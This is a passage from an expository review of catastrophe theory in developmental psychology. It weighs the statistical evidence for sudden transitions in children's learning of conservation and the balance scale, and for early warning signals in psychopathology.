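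Variance can also rise without a jump. On a test with 12 right-or-wrong questions, chance alone gives a score variance of 12p(1 − p), where p is the child's chance of answering each question correctly. That variance is 0.57 when p is 5% and 3 when p is 50%, so any child who improves gradually through the middle of the range becomes more variable on the way. Van der Maas and Molenaar knew about this problem and looked instead at inconsistent answers and unusual strategies. A trend inside the window also raises the variance. If the average climbs evenly from 4 to 8 during the window, it adds 1.33, so analysts have to remove the trend first.

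### The record of early warning signals

Outside developmental psychology, rising variance and autocorrelation are called early warning signals. Clinical researchers hoped to use them to predict changes in individual patients, such as a relapse into depression. The review *Early warning signals and critical transitions in psychopathology* described the evidence for such predictions as "mounting".

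By 2024, opinion had become less favorable. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, found little support for using the signals in clinical psychology. They collected the studies that had followed individuals closely enough to test the signals. Four of these allow a comparison between people whose symptoms changed suddenly and people whose symptoms did not. The figures are for rising autocorrelation in a moving window, and the ranges reflect different settings of the analysis.

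| People studied | Signal before a transition | Signal without a transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 122 young adults at risk | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| 41 adults in treatment for depression | 44% | 27% |

Among the young adults, the signal was as common in people with no transition as in people with one, so it didn't help tell them apart. In the remission study it was somewhat informative, but it missed more than half of the transitions. The studies used different designs and had few transitions (only nine in the treatment study), so the percentages could easily change with more people.

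The treatment study also shows how a weak signal can look strong. In *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals*, 89% of the people who had a transition showed rising autocorrelation in at least one of four measures of mood (positive and negative, each at high and low arousal). If each measure rose in 44% of people with a transition, independently of the others, 90% of them would show at least one rise. But if each also rose in 27% of people without a transition, 72% of them would show at least one rise too. Moods aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but a rise in any one of several measures is clearly much weaker evidence than it sounds.

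The poor record has several possible explanations, and not all of them count against the theory. Some sudden changes should have no warning. If a patient stops medication overnight or a close relative dies, the state can change before the old valley has had time to flatten. The flattening may also show up in a variable that nobody measured. In long studies, participants tend to use a narrower part of the rating scale over time, and the resulting fall in variance can hide a rise. Some gradual shifts also show the warning signs. Helmich and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot be certain which alarms are false unless they know what kind of change is coming.

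Simulations have weakened the hope that the signals work for every system. In *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals*, Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022) found that the signals are very sensitive to noise and that their appearance depends strongly on the details of the system. According to *Anticipating or merely characterizing change*, most applications so far have concerned simple transitions in which one valley disappears, but changes in mental health may well be more complicated. Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems in which only 13% of transitions had a detectable warning.

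### Which flags count for most

In 1995 van der Maas and Molenaar ranked the flags by how well they distinguish a jump from competing explanations. The next table shows their ranking alongside the gradual processes that can produce each flag.

| Flag | Data needed | Standing in 1995 | How gradual change can imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden jump | One person tested often | Necessary, not sufficient | Growth faster than the gap between tests |
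| Bimodality | Many people tested once | Necessary, not sufficient | Fast growth at different times in different people |
| Inaccessibility | Attempts to stay in the middle | Unique to the model | Few middle scores, if nobody tests whether people can stay there |
| Hysteresis | Normal variable swept up and down | Unique to catastrophe models | Delayed responses, with a gap that shrinks in slower sweeps |
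| Divergence | Splitting variable raised | Unique to catastrophe models | An ordinary interaction, if starting points already differ |
| Anomalous variance | Repeated measurements | Unique to the model | A flat single valley, a trend, or right-or-wrong scoring |
| Divergence of linear response | Small disturbances of known size | Apparently unique | A flat single valley |
| Critical slowing down | Repeated disturbances or closely spaced measurements | Apparently unique | A flat single valley |

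They advised finding as many flags as possible. By 2024 van der Maas no longer treated any single flag as sufficient, and gave inaccessibility with hysteresis as an example of a convincing combination.

The newer view accounts for the imitations better, because a count of flags can mislead. Very fast growth produces both a sudden jump and bimodality, so finding bimodality after a sudden jump adds little evidence. The same holds for the three signs of a flat valley. A simulated network that learns gradually can show four of the eight flags. Inaccessibility and hysteresis together are stronger evidence, because delayed responses, which are the easiest way to imitate hysteresis, would not stop a person from staying at an intermediate value. But this pair is also the hardest to obtain, since researchers need a control variable they can move in both directions and a way to hold the behaviour at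 an intermediate value.

### Fitting the cusp directly

A researcher can also fit the whole cusp model to data instead of looking for flags. In the late 1970s and 1980s Loren Cobb and his colleagues developed a way to do this with measurements taken once from each of many people. The researcher writes α and β as weighted sums of measured variables, such as age or political involvement, and computes y from the measured behaviour in the same way. A program then uses maximum likelihood estimation, searching for the weights that make the observed scores most probable under the cusp's distribution, where scores are likely in the valleys and unlikely on the hump.

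Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009) made the method available as a package for the statistical language R in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*. Cobb had suggested accepting a cusp if it fits better than linear regression, the relevant weights differ from zero, and at least 10% of the cases lie in the bifurcation set. Hartelman and Molenaar pointed out that fitting better than a straight line proves little, because a steep logistic curve does so too. The package therefore also fits a logistic curve, which can be as steep as the data require but always has a single stable value.

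For the Dutch survey on profit sharing, the BIC was 4,019 for the linear model, 3,986 for the logistic curve and 3,660 for the cusp. The cusp has a large advantage, but the logistic curve assumes a single cluster of scores around each predicted value. If something unmeasured divides people with the same politics and involvement into two groups, the cusp will fit better even if no one ever jumps. The same would happen with children who grow quickly but start at different ages for reasons the researcher did not record. Grasman and colleagues say that a good fit is unconvincing without the flags and a theory of why the system should have a potential.

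Cobb's method also requires independent data points. Successive scores from one person depend on each other, so the method isn't valid for time series. This means it can't take into account the order of events, which is what matters in hysteresis.

Another weakness is that the result depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a score y is three times as common near −1 and 1 as near 0, so there are two clusters. If we record y + y³ instead of y, the scores near −1 and 1 move to around −2 and 2 and spread over four times as much of the scale, while those near 0 hardly move. The density at the old peaks falls to three quarters of the density at 0, so the two clusters disappear. Hartelman and Molenaar applied the same transformation to a simulated time series and found that the number of peaks changed, although the transformed system was equivalent to the original.

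Wagenmakers, Molenaar and colleagues (2005), in *Transformation invariant stochastic catastrophe theory*, solved the problem for time series by multiplying the density at each value by a function that describes how strong the random disturbances are there. Researchers can estimate this product by counting how often successive observations fall on opposite sides of a given level. Relabelling the scale doesn't change these crossings. For example, when y rises past 1, y + y³ rises past 2. But according to Hartelman and Molenaar, reliable estimates generally need many observations at short intervals, which few studies of children have.

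For data without a time order, they proposed blurring the scores step by step until the jump disappears from the estimated curve. The more blurring this takes, the stronger the evidence for a jump. To judge the amount, they simulated data from a curve blurred just enough to have no jump, and counted how often the simulated data needed less blurring than the real data. In an example with children's predictions of a water level, the result was 0.87. This means that 13% of data sets from a borderline curve without a jump would need at least as much blurring, although they described 0.87 as the probability that a jump is present. The result is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold.

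Two other fitting methods, Stephen Guastello's regression and a program called GEMCAT, have a more basic fault. Both start from the equation for level ground, V′(y) = 0, which holds on top of the hump as well as at the bottom of a valley. With α = 0 and β = 3, GEMCAT's squared error for a score of 0 is zero, a perfect fit, although 0 is the top of the hump. A score of 1.5, close to the valley bottom at 1.73, has an error of 1.27. Under Cobb's distribution, in the form that the R package uses and with σ = 1, the score of 1.5 is about eight times as likely as the score of 0. So both methods favor observations that the cusp model predicts should be rare. In the artificial data set published with GEMCAT, 11 of the 50 cases were at unstable points.

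In 1992, Alexander and colleagues pointed out another flaw in Guastello's method. It predicts the change between two scores partly from the earlier score. If both scores are random numbers with the same variance, the method can still appear to explain half the variance in their difference, because the earlier score is part of that difference. Guastello replied with an analysis of random numbers that explained 55% of the variance, and concluded that the numbers conformed to a catastrophe. Grasman and colleagues seem right to call this reasoning misguided.

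### The 1977 attack and a late reply

These faults bear on Zahler and Sussmann's old complaint that nobody could tell whether data fitted a cusp. Van der Maas replied to their paper in 2024 because people still bring it up when he and his colleagues use catastrophe theory. They had asked how sudden a jump must be, and he replied that the test is stability, not speed. They had also said the theory made no testable predictions, and he offered the flags as examples. He answered the complaint about fit with Cobb's method.

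The flags are a stronger part of that answer than Cobb's method, because an experimenter can sweep a condition up and down and find no hysteresis, while Cobb's method depends on the scale of the score.

Zahler and Sussmann also objected to treating naturally discrete things as continuous variables. They thought it absurd, for example, that Zeeman treated aggression as a continuum. Van der Maas replies that aggression can run from verbal abuse through damage to belongings to severe violence, and that this ordering is useful in describing domestic violence. He admits that whether such an ordering can count as a quantity is one of the hardest questions in psychology.

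Van der Maas is less persuasive on falsifiability. The critics had called many applications both wrong and impossible to falsify, and he objects that these charges contradict each other, since a model that conflicts with data has been falsified. But a critic can fairly say that a particular version of a model failed and that its supporters could always adjust the model. Van der Maas himself grants that psychologists tend to modify a theory as soon as a result contradicts it.

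Catastrophe theory treats two systems as equivalent if a smooth transformation turns one into the other. Hartelman and Molenaar showed that if researchers may choose any such transformation after seeing the data, they can make every finite set of observations fit a cusp perfectly, even points on a straight line. A fitted cusp is then no evidence of a jump. Cobb avoided this problem by allowing only linear transformations, and Hartelman and Molenaar avoided it by smoothing the data first.

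## Does the learning of conservation show the signs?

Studies of conservation have found good evidence for two of the eight flags, the sudden jump and bimodality. These are also the two that fast but gradual growth most easily mimics. The evidence for anomalous variance and hysteresis is much weaker, and most of it comes from experiments that van der Maas and Molenaar reported in 1995.

### A conflict between appearance and understanding

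Their cusp model treats the conservation task as a conflict between the look of the glasses, which pulls the child towards the wrong answer, and the child's cognitive capacity, which pulls towards the right one. The behavioural variable is the chance of answering correctly. The difference between the two pulls acts as the normal variable, because it decides which answer has the advantage. Their sum acts as the splitting variable, because two strong opposing pulls leave no stable middle. Zeeman's model of the enraged and frightened dog has the same form.

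We can try this out with invented numbers. Let M be the misleading pull of appearance and C the child's capacity, and set α = C − M and β = C + M. Van der Maas and Molenaar distinguished four groups of children, which correspond to these combinations:

| Group | M | C | α | β | Stable states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (chance) |
| Nonconservers | 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 | −2.10 |
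| Transitional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | −1.73 and 1.73 |
| Conservers | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.10 |

Guessers don't understand the instructions or aren't interested in the task, so they score at chance. Most models of conservation leave them out. A transitional child could be in either state.

Van der Maas and Molenaar had to assume how the two pulls change with age, because the cusp equation doesn't specify the order in which a child passes through these groups. They proposed that the misleading pull grows first, then capacity grows, and finally the misleading pull weakens. This fits earlier findings that very young children score at chance, four- to six-year-olds below it and older children above it.

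On the invented scale, suppose M stays at 3 while C rises from 0 to 3. The child enters the bifurcation set when C is about 0.5 but keeps giving wrong answers, because the lower valley still exists. If M then falls, that valley disappears when M is about 0.5, and the child jumps. Van der Maas and Molenaar call the whole period inside the bifurcation set the transition, so a child can be in transition for months before the score changes. During that time, a more misleading display or a distracting second task should be able to make a child who has begun to conserve switch suddenly back to the wrong answer.

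An older model shows what the cusp adds. In 1969 John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill wrote the chance of success as

P = Pₐ × P_b^(1−k)

where Pₐ is the chance that the child has the necessary mental operation available, P_b is lower for harder tasks, and k is the child's growing ability to overcome the difficulty. For a task with P_b = 0.5, success climbs from 0 to 0.5 as Pₐ rises from 0 to 1, and then to 1 as k does the same. A child could stop anywhere along the way. Flavell and Wohlwill also expected children in transition to waver between answers, but van der Maas and Molenaar point out that this doesn't follow from the formula.

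Peter Preece's 1980 cusp model is more similar to van der Maas and Molenaar's, since it also uses misleading appearance as a control variable. But the child is wrong in both of its states, thinking either that the taller column has more or that the wider one does. In their model, the child moves between "the taller one has more" and "they are equal". Preece would therefore expect hysteresis between two wrong answers, whereas van der Maas and Molenaar would expect it between a wrong answer and the right one.

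### Bentler's 560 children

The clearest evidence for bimodality comes from data that Peter Bentler published in 1970, before either cusp model existed. He gave the scores of 560 children, in eight half-year age groups from 4 to 8, on a conservation test with 12 questions. When van der Maas and Molenaar reanalysed the scores in 1992, they found two distinct clusters. The clusters stayed in roughly the same places from one age group to the next, while the share of children in the upper one grew. If all the children had improved slowly together, there would have been a single cluster moving up through the middle of the scale.

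In *Transitions in complex systems*, a chapter of his 2024 textbook, van der Maas fitted the cusp model to these scores. The model fitted better when age affected only the normal variable, α, so age appears to tilt the ground without raising the hump. A small change in tilt can move many children between the clusters while hardly moving the clusters themselves. With β = 3 and σ = 1, for example, raising α from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the share in the upper valley from about 4% to 96%, but the bottom of that valley moves only from 1.64 to 1.81.

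Bentler's data are therefore strong evidence against slow growth, but much weaker evidence against fast growth that starts at different ages in different children. To distinguish fast growth from a jump, researchers had to follow individual children closely.

### A test that children could take alone

In the traditional test, an experimenter pours the liquid and asks the child to explain each answer. Repeating this every few weeks with a hundred children would have taken too much of the researchers' and the school's time. Van der Maas and Molenaar instead drew the glasses on a computer screen, with an arrow to show the pouring, and children pressed one of three keys to answer "this side more", "equal" or "that side more".

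They adapted a method from the psychologist Robert Siegler, who worked out which rule a child was following from the pattern of answers to carefully chosen questions. The main questions came in two kinds. In an equality question, two equal amounts end up at different heights. In an inequality question, the amounts differ from the start, but the computer pours one of them into a glass of just the right width to make the heights equal. The version for repeated testing had three questions of each kind, so the common rules lead to these scores:

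| Rule | Answer to equality questions | Answer to inequality questions | Correct out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the height | Taller has more | Equal | 0 |
| Height first, width if heights match | Taller has more | Wider has more | 3 |
| Always equal | Equal | Equal | 3 |
| Conserve | Equal | Wider has more | 6 |

Two other questions used identical glasses, where comparing heights gives the right answer. Even a nonconserver should get these right, so mistakes helped identify children who were guessing.

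To check the new computer test, van der Maas and Molenaar gave a longer version of it and the traditional test to 94 children aged 6 to 11. The computer test had a reliability of .88, where 1 would mean no random error, and it correlated .75 with the traditional test. The two tests were about equally difficult, with 62% and 59% correct, and they agreed on whether a child could conserve in 79 of the 94 cases. That is good enough for comparing groups, but the 15 disagreements make it risky to classify an individual child from a single session.

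### Eleven sessions in seven months

The main study followed 101 children, aged 6.2 to 10.6 at the start, from four classes at one school. Each classroom had a computer, and after the first session the children took the test by themselves as part of their normal schoolwork. There were 11 sessions in seven months, about one every three weeks.

Forty-two children used the height rule at some point but never conserved, and 20 conserved at some point but never used the height rule. Another eight mostly guessed or followed irrelevant strategies. The remaining 31 used both the height rule and the conserving rule during the study, and van der Maas and Molenaar classified them as transitional. Twenty-four of these 31 showed a sharp rise in their scores between two sessions. A few of the others slipped back to nonconserving answers, and some used rare strategies for several sessions. The 70 children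 outside the transitional group did not improve significantly between the first session and the last.

Van der Maas and Molenaar then aligned the records of the 24 children so that every rise fell at the same point, and fitted a regression with a step at that point and a straight-line trend. The step and trend together explained 88% of the variance, but the trend added little once the step was included (t = 1.57, p = .12, compared with t = 20.25 for the step). The step also explained more variance than a sixth-order polynomial, a flexible curve with up to five turning points.

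These figures describe the rises well but are a weak test of whether they were jumps. The researchers had selected the children for sharp rises and then aligned the records on those rises, so a step was almost certain to fit better than a straight line. The regression also treated 186 scores from 24 children as independent. But selection alone would not make the scores stay high after the rise. If the scores had been random, aligning them on each child's largest rise would have produced one low score followed by one high score, with the rest near the average, and a step could not have explained most of the variance.

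The abrupt change in 24 of the 31 transitional children is more informative. A gradual rise that takes longer than three weeks cannot fit between two sessions three weeks apart, and a session will sometimes fall partway through a shorter one. If every transitional child had improved steadily over two weeks, we would expect only about 10 of the 31 to show an abrupt change. We would expect about 21 if the rise had taken one week, and the observed 24 if it had taken about five days. Missed sessions allow for a slower rise, because one missed session doubles the gap to six weeks, and 265 of the 1,111 possible records were missing.

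Van der Maas and Molenaar could not rule out a very fast continuous rise, but one child switched from nonconserver to conserver during a single session, in a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of the test. This child had answered as a nonconserver in every earlier session and answered as a conserver in every later one. The case is striking, but it is only one child, and even a change within 30 seconds could in principle be a fast, continuous passage through stable intermediate states.

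### Do right-or-wrong questions create the clusters?

A small calculation supports van der Maas and Molenaar's view that right-or-wrong marking does not by itself create two clusters. If a child has a 50% chance of getting each of six questions right, independently of the others, the child will get all six right or all six wrong only about 3% of the time, and most scores will be in the middle. Clusters at the two ends appear only if children answer consistently, as they do when they follow a rule.

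A more direct check avoids right-or-wrong scoring. The computer test included four extra items that showed the child a filled glass and an empty one. The child adjusted the water level in the empty glass until the amounts seemed equal, so the answer was a height that could take any value within the glass.

Hartelman and Molenaar analysed 721 answers to one of these items from the longitudinal study. The answers clustered around the correct level, set at 0, and around 0.75 cm, the level of the water in the first glass. Older children answered near 0.75 cm less often. The smoothing test gave the suggestive but inconclusive result of 0.87 for this item, and similar results for two of the other three. *Constrained and unconstrained multivariate normal finite mixture modeling of Piagetian data* (2004) applied mixture models to continuous answers that 101 children gave on four occasions. The results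 were again broadly consistent with distinct ways of responding.

So the scoring did not create the two clusters. But a continuous scale cannot show whether a child jumped from one rule to the other. A child might match the water levels on most items this month, half of them next month and few the month after. Every answer would fall in one of the two clusters, even though the child was switching rules gradually. Studies of how children learn to solve equations have usually found this kind of gradual change, with children using old and new strategies side by side. In conservation, 24 of the 31 transitional children changed abruptly, so their switch probably did not take several months, but it could have taken several days.

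### Unsteady answers

The variance of right-or-wrong scores rises in the middle of the scale anyway, so van der Maas and Molenaar used three other measures to look for anomalous variance.

First, they repeated four of the main questions at the end of the test and counted how many answers had changed. Transitional children sometimes changed their answers, but guessers did so more often. Next, they looked at how often children alternated between answers, and found nothing that set the transitional group apart.

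The third measure, the use of unusual strategies, was more promising. Excluding guesses, children used the "always equal" rule 27 times. Transitional children accounted for 15 of these uses, significantly more than the eight or so expected from their share of the records (249 of 846; p = .01). Seven transitional children used the rule just before they began to conserve. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggested that these children had discovered the right answer to the equality questions and then overgeneralised it to the inequality questions, though only the children's explanations could confirm this.

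The rule separates transitional children from stable nonconservers better than it separates them from guessers. It accounts for 6.0% of the transitional children's records, 5.1% of the guessers', 2.5% of the conservers' and 1.3% of the nonconservers'. The guessers' figure is based on only three uses, so the comparison is rough. The significance test also counts each use separately, even if several came from one child.

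As van der Maas and Molenaar admitted, it isn't clear that this is anomalous variance. A child can follow an unusual rule quite steadily. "Always equal" also gives three right answers out of six, which puts the child exactly halfway between the two clusters. If children stayed there for long, that would be evidence against inaccessibility. The rule was too rare to provide such evidence, but some children seem to have passed through a recognisable halfway step on the way to conservation.

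### Rolling the clay out and back

To test for hysteresis, van der Maas and Molenaar varied how misleading the task looked, as Preece had suggested. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, lengthened it to 20, 40 and 80 cm, then shortened it again through the same lengths. At each length, the child compared its weight with that of an unchanged ball. A child with hysteresis should switch answers at some length as the sausage gets longer and switch back at a shorter length as it gets shorter.

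One child did this. As the sausage got longer, he thought the ball was heavier at 10 and 20 cm and the sausage was heavier at 40 and 80 cm. As the sausage got shorter, he went on calling it heavier until it was back to 10 cm. But when the researchers tested him again, he switched back to the ball at a greater length than the one at which he had switched to the sausage.

Of the 65 children, 43 gave the right answer every time and four gave the same wrong answer every time, which left 18 who changed their minds. Eight of these children, some of them tested more than once, produced 11 patterns that the researchers could interpret:

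| Pattern | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Switched back at a shorter length, as hysteresis predicts | 2 |
| Switched back at the same length (Maxwell pattern) | 1 |
| Switched back at a greater length | 5 |
| Switched only once | 3 |

The children weren't simply guessing. Someone choosing among the three answers at random would switch once on the way out and once on the way back in only about one test in 40. But the positions of the switches don't support hysteresis. If each switch were equally likely to come at any of the three steps, a third of these children's double switches would go in the predicted direction. Two of the eight did, and five went the opposite way, which the cusp model doesn't predict.

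The two patterns in the predicted direction don't help us choose between the cusp models either. One was a switch between two wrong answers, as in Preece's model, and the other was a switch between the right answer and a wrong one.

The design may have been too crude to find a real effect. Each step doubled or halved the length, so a child whose two switch points were 25 and 35 cm would have appeared to switch at the same place. Only transitional children should show hysteresis, and there were few of them. These problems could hide hysteresis, but they don't explain why most of the double switches went the wrong way. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the results inconclusive but promising, and said it would be naive to expect a convincing demonstration at the first attempt.

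They also built a computer version with liquid and gave it to 80 children from the longitudinal study. Four showed a hysteresis pattern and two switched once. Three of these six belonged to the transitional group. One child had answered as a nonconserver in every session before this test and as a conserver in every session after it. The test came between the seventh and eighth sessions, so it may have helped cause the change.

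As an alternative, van der Maas and Molenaar proposed countersuggestion, a traditional part of Piaget's interviews in which the experimenter argues for the opposite of the child's answer. In the cusp model, this is like pushing the ball over the hump to see whether there is another valley on the far side. If the child adopts the new answer and keeps it, the second state may already exist, though children also agree with adults to be polite. Because countersuggestion changes the child's state rather than a control variable, it would test for two stable states more directly than for hysteresis.

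### The verdict and later work

Van der Maas and Molenaar concluded that their results, together with earlier findings, made a strong case for a discontinuity in the learning of conservation. They were more cautious about their cusp model, because they had no evidence that cognitive capacity was one of its control variables. They considered bimodality and inaccessibility well supported by earlier research and said hysteresis needed more work. They listed divergence, divergence of linear response and critical slowing down as not demonstrated.

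This verdict seems generous, since they did not regard sudden jumps and bimodality as sufficient. They gave more weight to inaccessibility, but the evidence for it was the shortage of middle scores. Nobody had brought a child to a middle score and checked whether the child could stay there.

Later work on conservation mostly improved the statistics. Hartelman, van der Maas and Molenaar (1998), in *Detecting and modelling developmental transitions*, revisited how to measure the flags in conservation research and compared ways of fitting transition models. The mixture analysis of 2004 also had 101 children, so it probably drew on the same group. These analyses strengthen the case for two ways of responding, but they don't independently replicate the sharp rises or provide the missing evidence of hysteresis. In *Transitions in complex systems*, van der Maas recalls that his task was to prove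 Piaget's hypothesis and calls his success "debatable". His example of hysteresis in Piaget's tasks comes from the balance scale, where an experimenter can move a weight along the arm in small steps.

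## Do the balance scale and other tasks show them?

On the balance scale, children showed four of the five flags that Jansen and van der Maas looked for, a better result than on conservation tasks. But hysteresis, the most important of the four, appeared in only seven of the 314 children in their first experiment, and gradual learners could also have produced those seven patterns. The strongest evidence for hysteresis comes from laboratory studies of adults, where an experimenter can repeatedly raise and lower a condition in small steps.

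### Four rules for one scale

The scale has a row of pegs on each side of its pivot. An experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the arm still, then asks which side would go down without the pin, or whether the arm would stay level. The answer depends on the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot. Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder devised the task, and in 1976 Siegler used it to study the rules children use.

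*A Connectionist Model of a Continuous Developmental Transition* (Schapiro, 2009) describes Siegler's four rules. A child using Rule I compares only the number of weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when both sides have the same number of weights. A child using Rule III always considers both, and guesses or muddles through when one side has more weights and the other has them further out. Rule IV is to compare the torques, which only a minority of adolescents and adults do.

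Siegler used six types of item. The numbers below are invented, and peg 1 is the closest to the pivot.

| Item type | Left side | Right side | Side that falls | Rule I answer | Rule II answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | 3 weights, peg 2 | 3 weights, peg 2 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Weight | 3 weights, peg 2 | 1 weight, peg 2 | Left | Left | Left |
| Distance | 2 weights, peg 3 | 2 weights, peg 1 | Left | Neither | Left |
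| Conflict-weight | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | Left | Left | Left |
| Conflict-distance | 3 weights, peg 1 | 2 weights, peg 3 | Right | Left | Left |
| Conflict-balance | 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | Neither | Left | Left |

Only the distance items separate Rule I from Rule II, so tests of that transition rely on them.

Researchers disagree about whether children really follow rules. Siegler assigned a child to a rule when enough answers matched it. Jansen and van der Maas called this criterion arbitrary in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) and replaced it with latent class analysis, a kind of mixture model that estimates how many groups are needed to explain people's patterns of answers. Schapiro objects that the method assumes separate groups from the start. If children differ only by degrees, the analysis can still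 divide the range into a few classes and fit the data well.

Children are also more likely to answer according to a more advanced rule when the torques on the two sides differ more. The size of the difference would not affect a child who strictly followed Rule I or Rule II. Jansen and van der Maas replied that the effect exists only at extreme differences, while Schapiro sees a clear trend at every level. The effect bears on whether children follow fixed rules, but it doesn't settle whether they jump, because in the cusp model a larger difference can push a child who is already close to the edge into the other valley.

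### Raising and lowering the distance

In Jansen and van der Maas's cusp model of the task, the behavioural variable was the number of distance items a child answered correctly. The normal variable was the child's ability to notice the difference in distance, which they could influence by moving the weights further apart. They chose the number of weights as the splitting variable because a bigger pile makes weight more conspicuous and should make children stick more firmly to whichever rule they use.

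Experiment 1 was a paper-and-pencil test with 314 children aged 6 to 10. For each of 40 drawings of a scale, the child circled a picture of what would happen without the pin. After some practice, the children took a pretest, a series to test for hysteresis, a posttest, a control series and a divergence test.

The pretest and posttest each had six items. Three were distance items, and the weight, conflict-weight and conflict-distance types supplied one each. The researchers dropped the conflict-weight item from the analysis because scores on it correlated negatively with scores on the others. On the remaining five items, a child using Rule I would get one right, and a child using Rule II would get four. The children's scores clustered at one and four. The divergence test had six distance items, and scores on it clustered at zero and six, with few in between.

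That last result is only limited evidence of a jump, because all six items had the same difference in distance, two pegs. A child's sensitivity might grow gradually, so that the child at first notices only a difference of five pegs, then four, then three. This child would get all six items wrong until a difference of two became noticeable, and would soon afterwards get all six right. The shortage of middle scores is also weak evidence of inaccessibility because, as with conservation, nobody tried to keep a child in the middle.

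In the hysteresis series, the children answered nine distance items in which the difference between the two distances first grew and then shrank. A child who consistently used Rule I should get them all wrong, and one who consistently used Rule II should get them all right, but a child about to change rules might switch partway. The control series had nine distance items with a constant difference of three pegs, and only the shade of the weights changed, from black to white and back.

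The next table gives the number of children who showed each pattern. In the examples, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one, and the difference is assumed to rise from one peg to five and then fall back to one.

| Pattern | Example | Distance changed | Only shade changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden jump, with no switch back | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 26 | 9 |
| Hysteresis | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 7 | 0 |
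| Maxwell pattern | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 11 | 0 |

### What seven children can carry

Under the cusp model, a hysteresis pattern is sufficient evidence of a discontinuity, so the case for one depends heavily on these seven children. They make up only 2.2% of the sample, but a small share is consistent with the model, since most children had settled on one rule and only those near a transition should switch. The switches weren't random, since eighteen children switched in both directions when the distance changed and none did when only the shade changed.

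But the control series can't distinguish hysteresis from a gradual sensitivity to distance, because its distance never varied. Imagine a child with a single valley, whose chance of answering correctly simply rises with the difference. The child is always wrong at one peg, right 20% of the time at two and 80% at three, and always right at four and five. If each answer is independent of the others, the nine items produce these patterns:

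| Pattern | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Maxwell pattern | 46% |
| Hysteresis | 23% |
| Reversed, with the switch back at a larger difference than the switch up | 23% |
| Irregular | 8% |

So there would be two Maxwell patterns for every hysteresis pattern. Among 18 children who showed one or the other, we would expect 12 Maxwell patterns and 6 hysteresis patterns. Jansen and van der Maas found 11 and 7.

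This single-valley model also predicts about six reversed patterns, which children with two valleys should hardly ever produce. The number of reversed patterns would therefore be more informative than the number of hysteresis patterns. In the clay test of conservation, reversed patterns outnumbered hysteresis patterns by five to two.

Even if there were no reversed patterns, learning during the test could explain the results. A child who could notice a difference of four pegs at the start of the series and three by the end would switch up at four and still be right at three on the way back, which looks exactly like hysteresis. Some children probably were learning, because a significant number who had scored one on the pretest scored higher on the posttest.

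A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the series the other way, from large differences to small ones and back. A child with hysteresis would keep answering correctly down to a small difference, then stop and need a larger one to start again. A child who was learning would start again at a smaller difference than the one where they had stopped.

The 26 jump patterns are ambiguous for a similar reason. These children may have had a hysteresis loop so wide that even the smallest difference could not make them switch back, or they may have learned that distance matters. Nine children made the same one-way change when the distance stayed constant, so about a third of the jumps may have had nothing to do with distance. The true share could be higher, because some of the children who were most ready to change had already changed before the control series.

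The test for divergence did not find it. Three items had one weight on each side and three had five, but scores on the five-weight items were not significantly more bimodal. This is a problem for a claim of hysteresis. Ploeger and her colleagues argue in *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion* that the cusp model requires divergence wherever there is hysteresis, because the two valleys must merge if the splitting variable goes low enough. Jansen and van der Maas may have chosen the wrong splitting variable. An effect would also have been hard to detect, since scores were already clustered at the two ends.

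In Experiment 2, Jansen and van der Maas gave an adapted version of the test to 302 children of the same ages. *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* concludes that bimodality, an inaccessible region, hysteresis and sudden jumps were all clear, and that four flags out of five strongly support a discontinuity. That conclusion seems too strong, because the seven hysteresis patterns are about what gradual sensitivity would produce, and Schapiro and McClelland obtained the same four flags from a simulated network that learns gradually.

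In 2002, Jansen and van der Maas concluded that on the balance scale, only the transition from Rule I to Rule II and the transition to Rule IV met their criteria for rules, one of which is discontinuity.

*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007), a later training study, points to the same difference between transitions. The changes induced by training were still present two weeks later only in children who had started with Rule I. We would expect this if these children had reached a new stable state and those who started with Rule II had not. However, people also retain what they have learned gradually, so lasting change doesn't show that there was a jump.

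### Guessing under time pressure

Adults make more mistakes when they answer quickly, and experimenters can easily control how much they reward speed. Dutilh and his colleagues used both facts in *A phase transition model for the speed-accuracy trade-off in response time experiments* (2011), which includes the game that rewarded people for getting 75% of their answers right. There are two rival models. In the older fast guess model, people also mix guesses with careful answers, but this model doesn't predict hysteresis. In the boundary model, people only change how much evidence they wait for, and this doesn't predict two clusters of response times.

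The researchers tested one prediction against each rival. When they gradually changed the reward for speed and accuracy, they found hysteresis. When they asked people in the 75% game for something between guessing and careful answering, response times formed two clusters. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than those from the balance scale, because they include both hysteresis and a direct attempt to keep people between the two ways of responding.

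It may not apply to all fast decisions, though. Van Maanen, in *Speed-accuracy trade-off behavior*, tested whether people mix two ways of responding in another task. If a share p of the answers are guesses, the distribution of response times t is

f(t) = p g(t) + (1 − p) c(t)

where g is the distribution for guesses and c the one for careful answers. Changing the share from p to q changes f(t) by (q − p)(g(t) − c(t)). This is zero wherever g and c are equal, whatever the two shares are. So if people really do mix two ways of responding, the curves for different levels of time pressure must all cross at the same response time.

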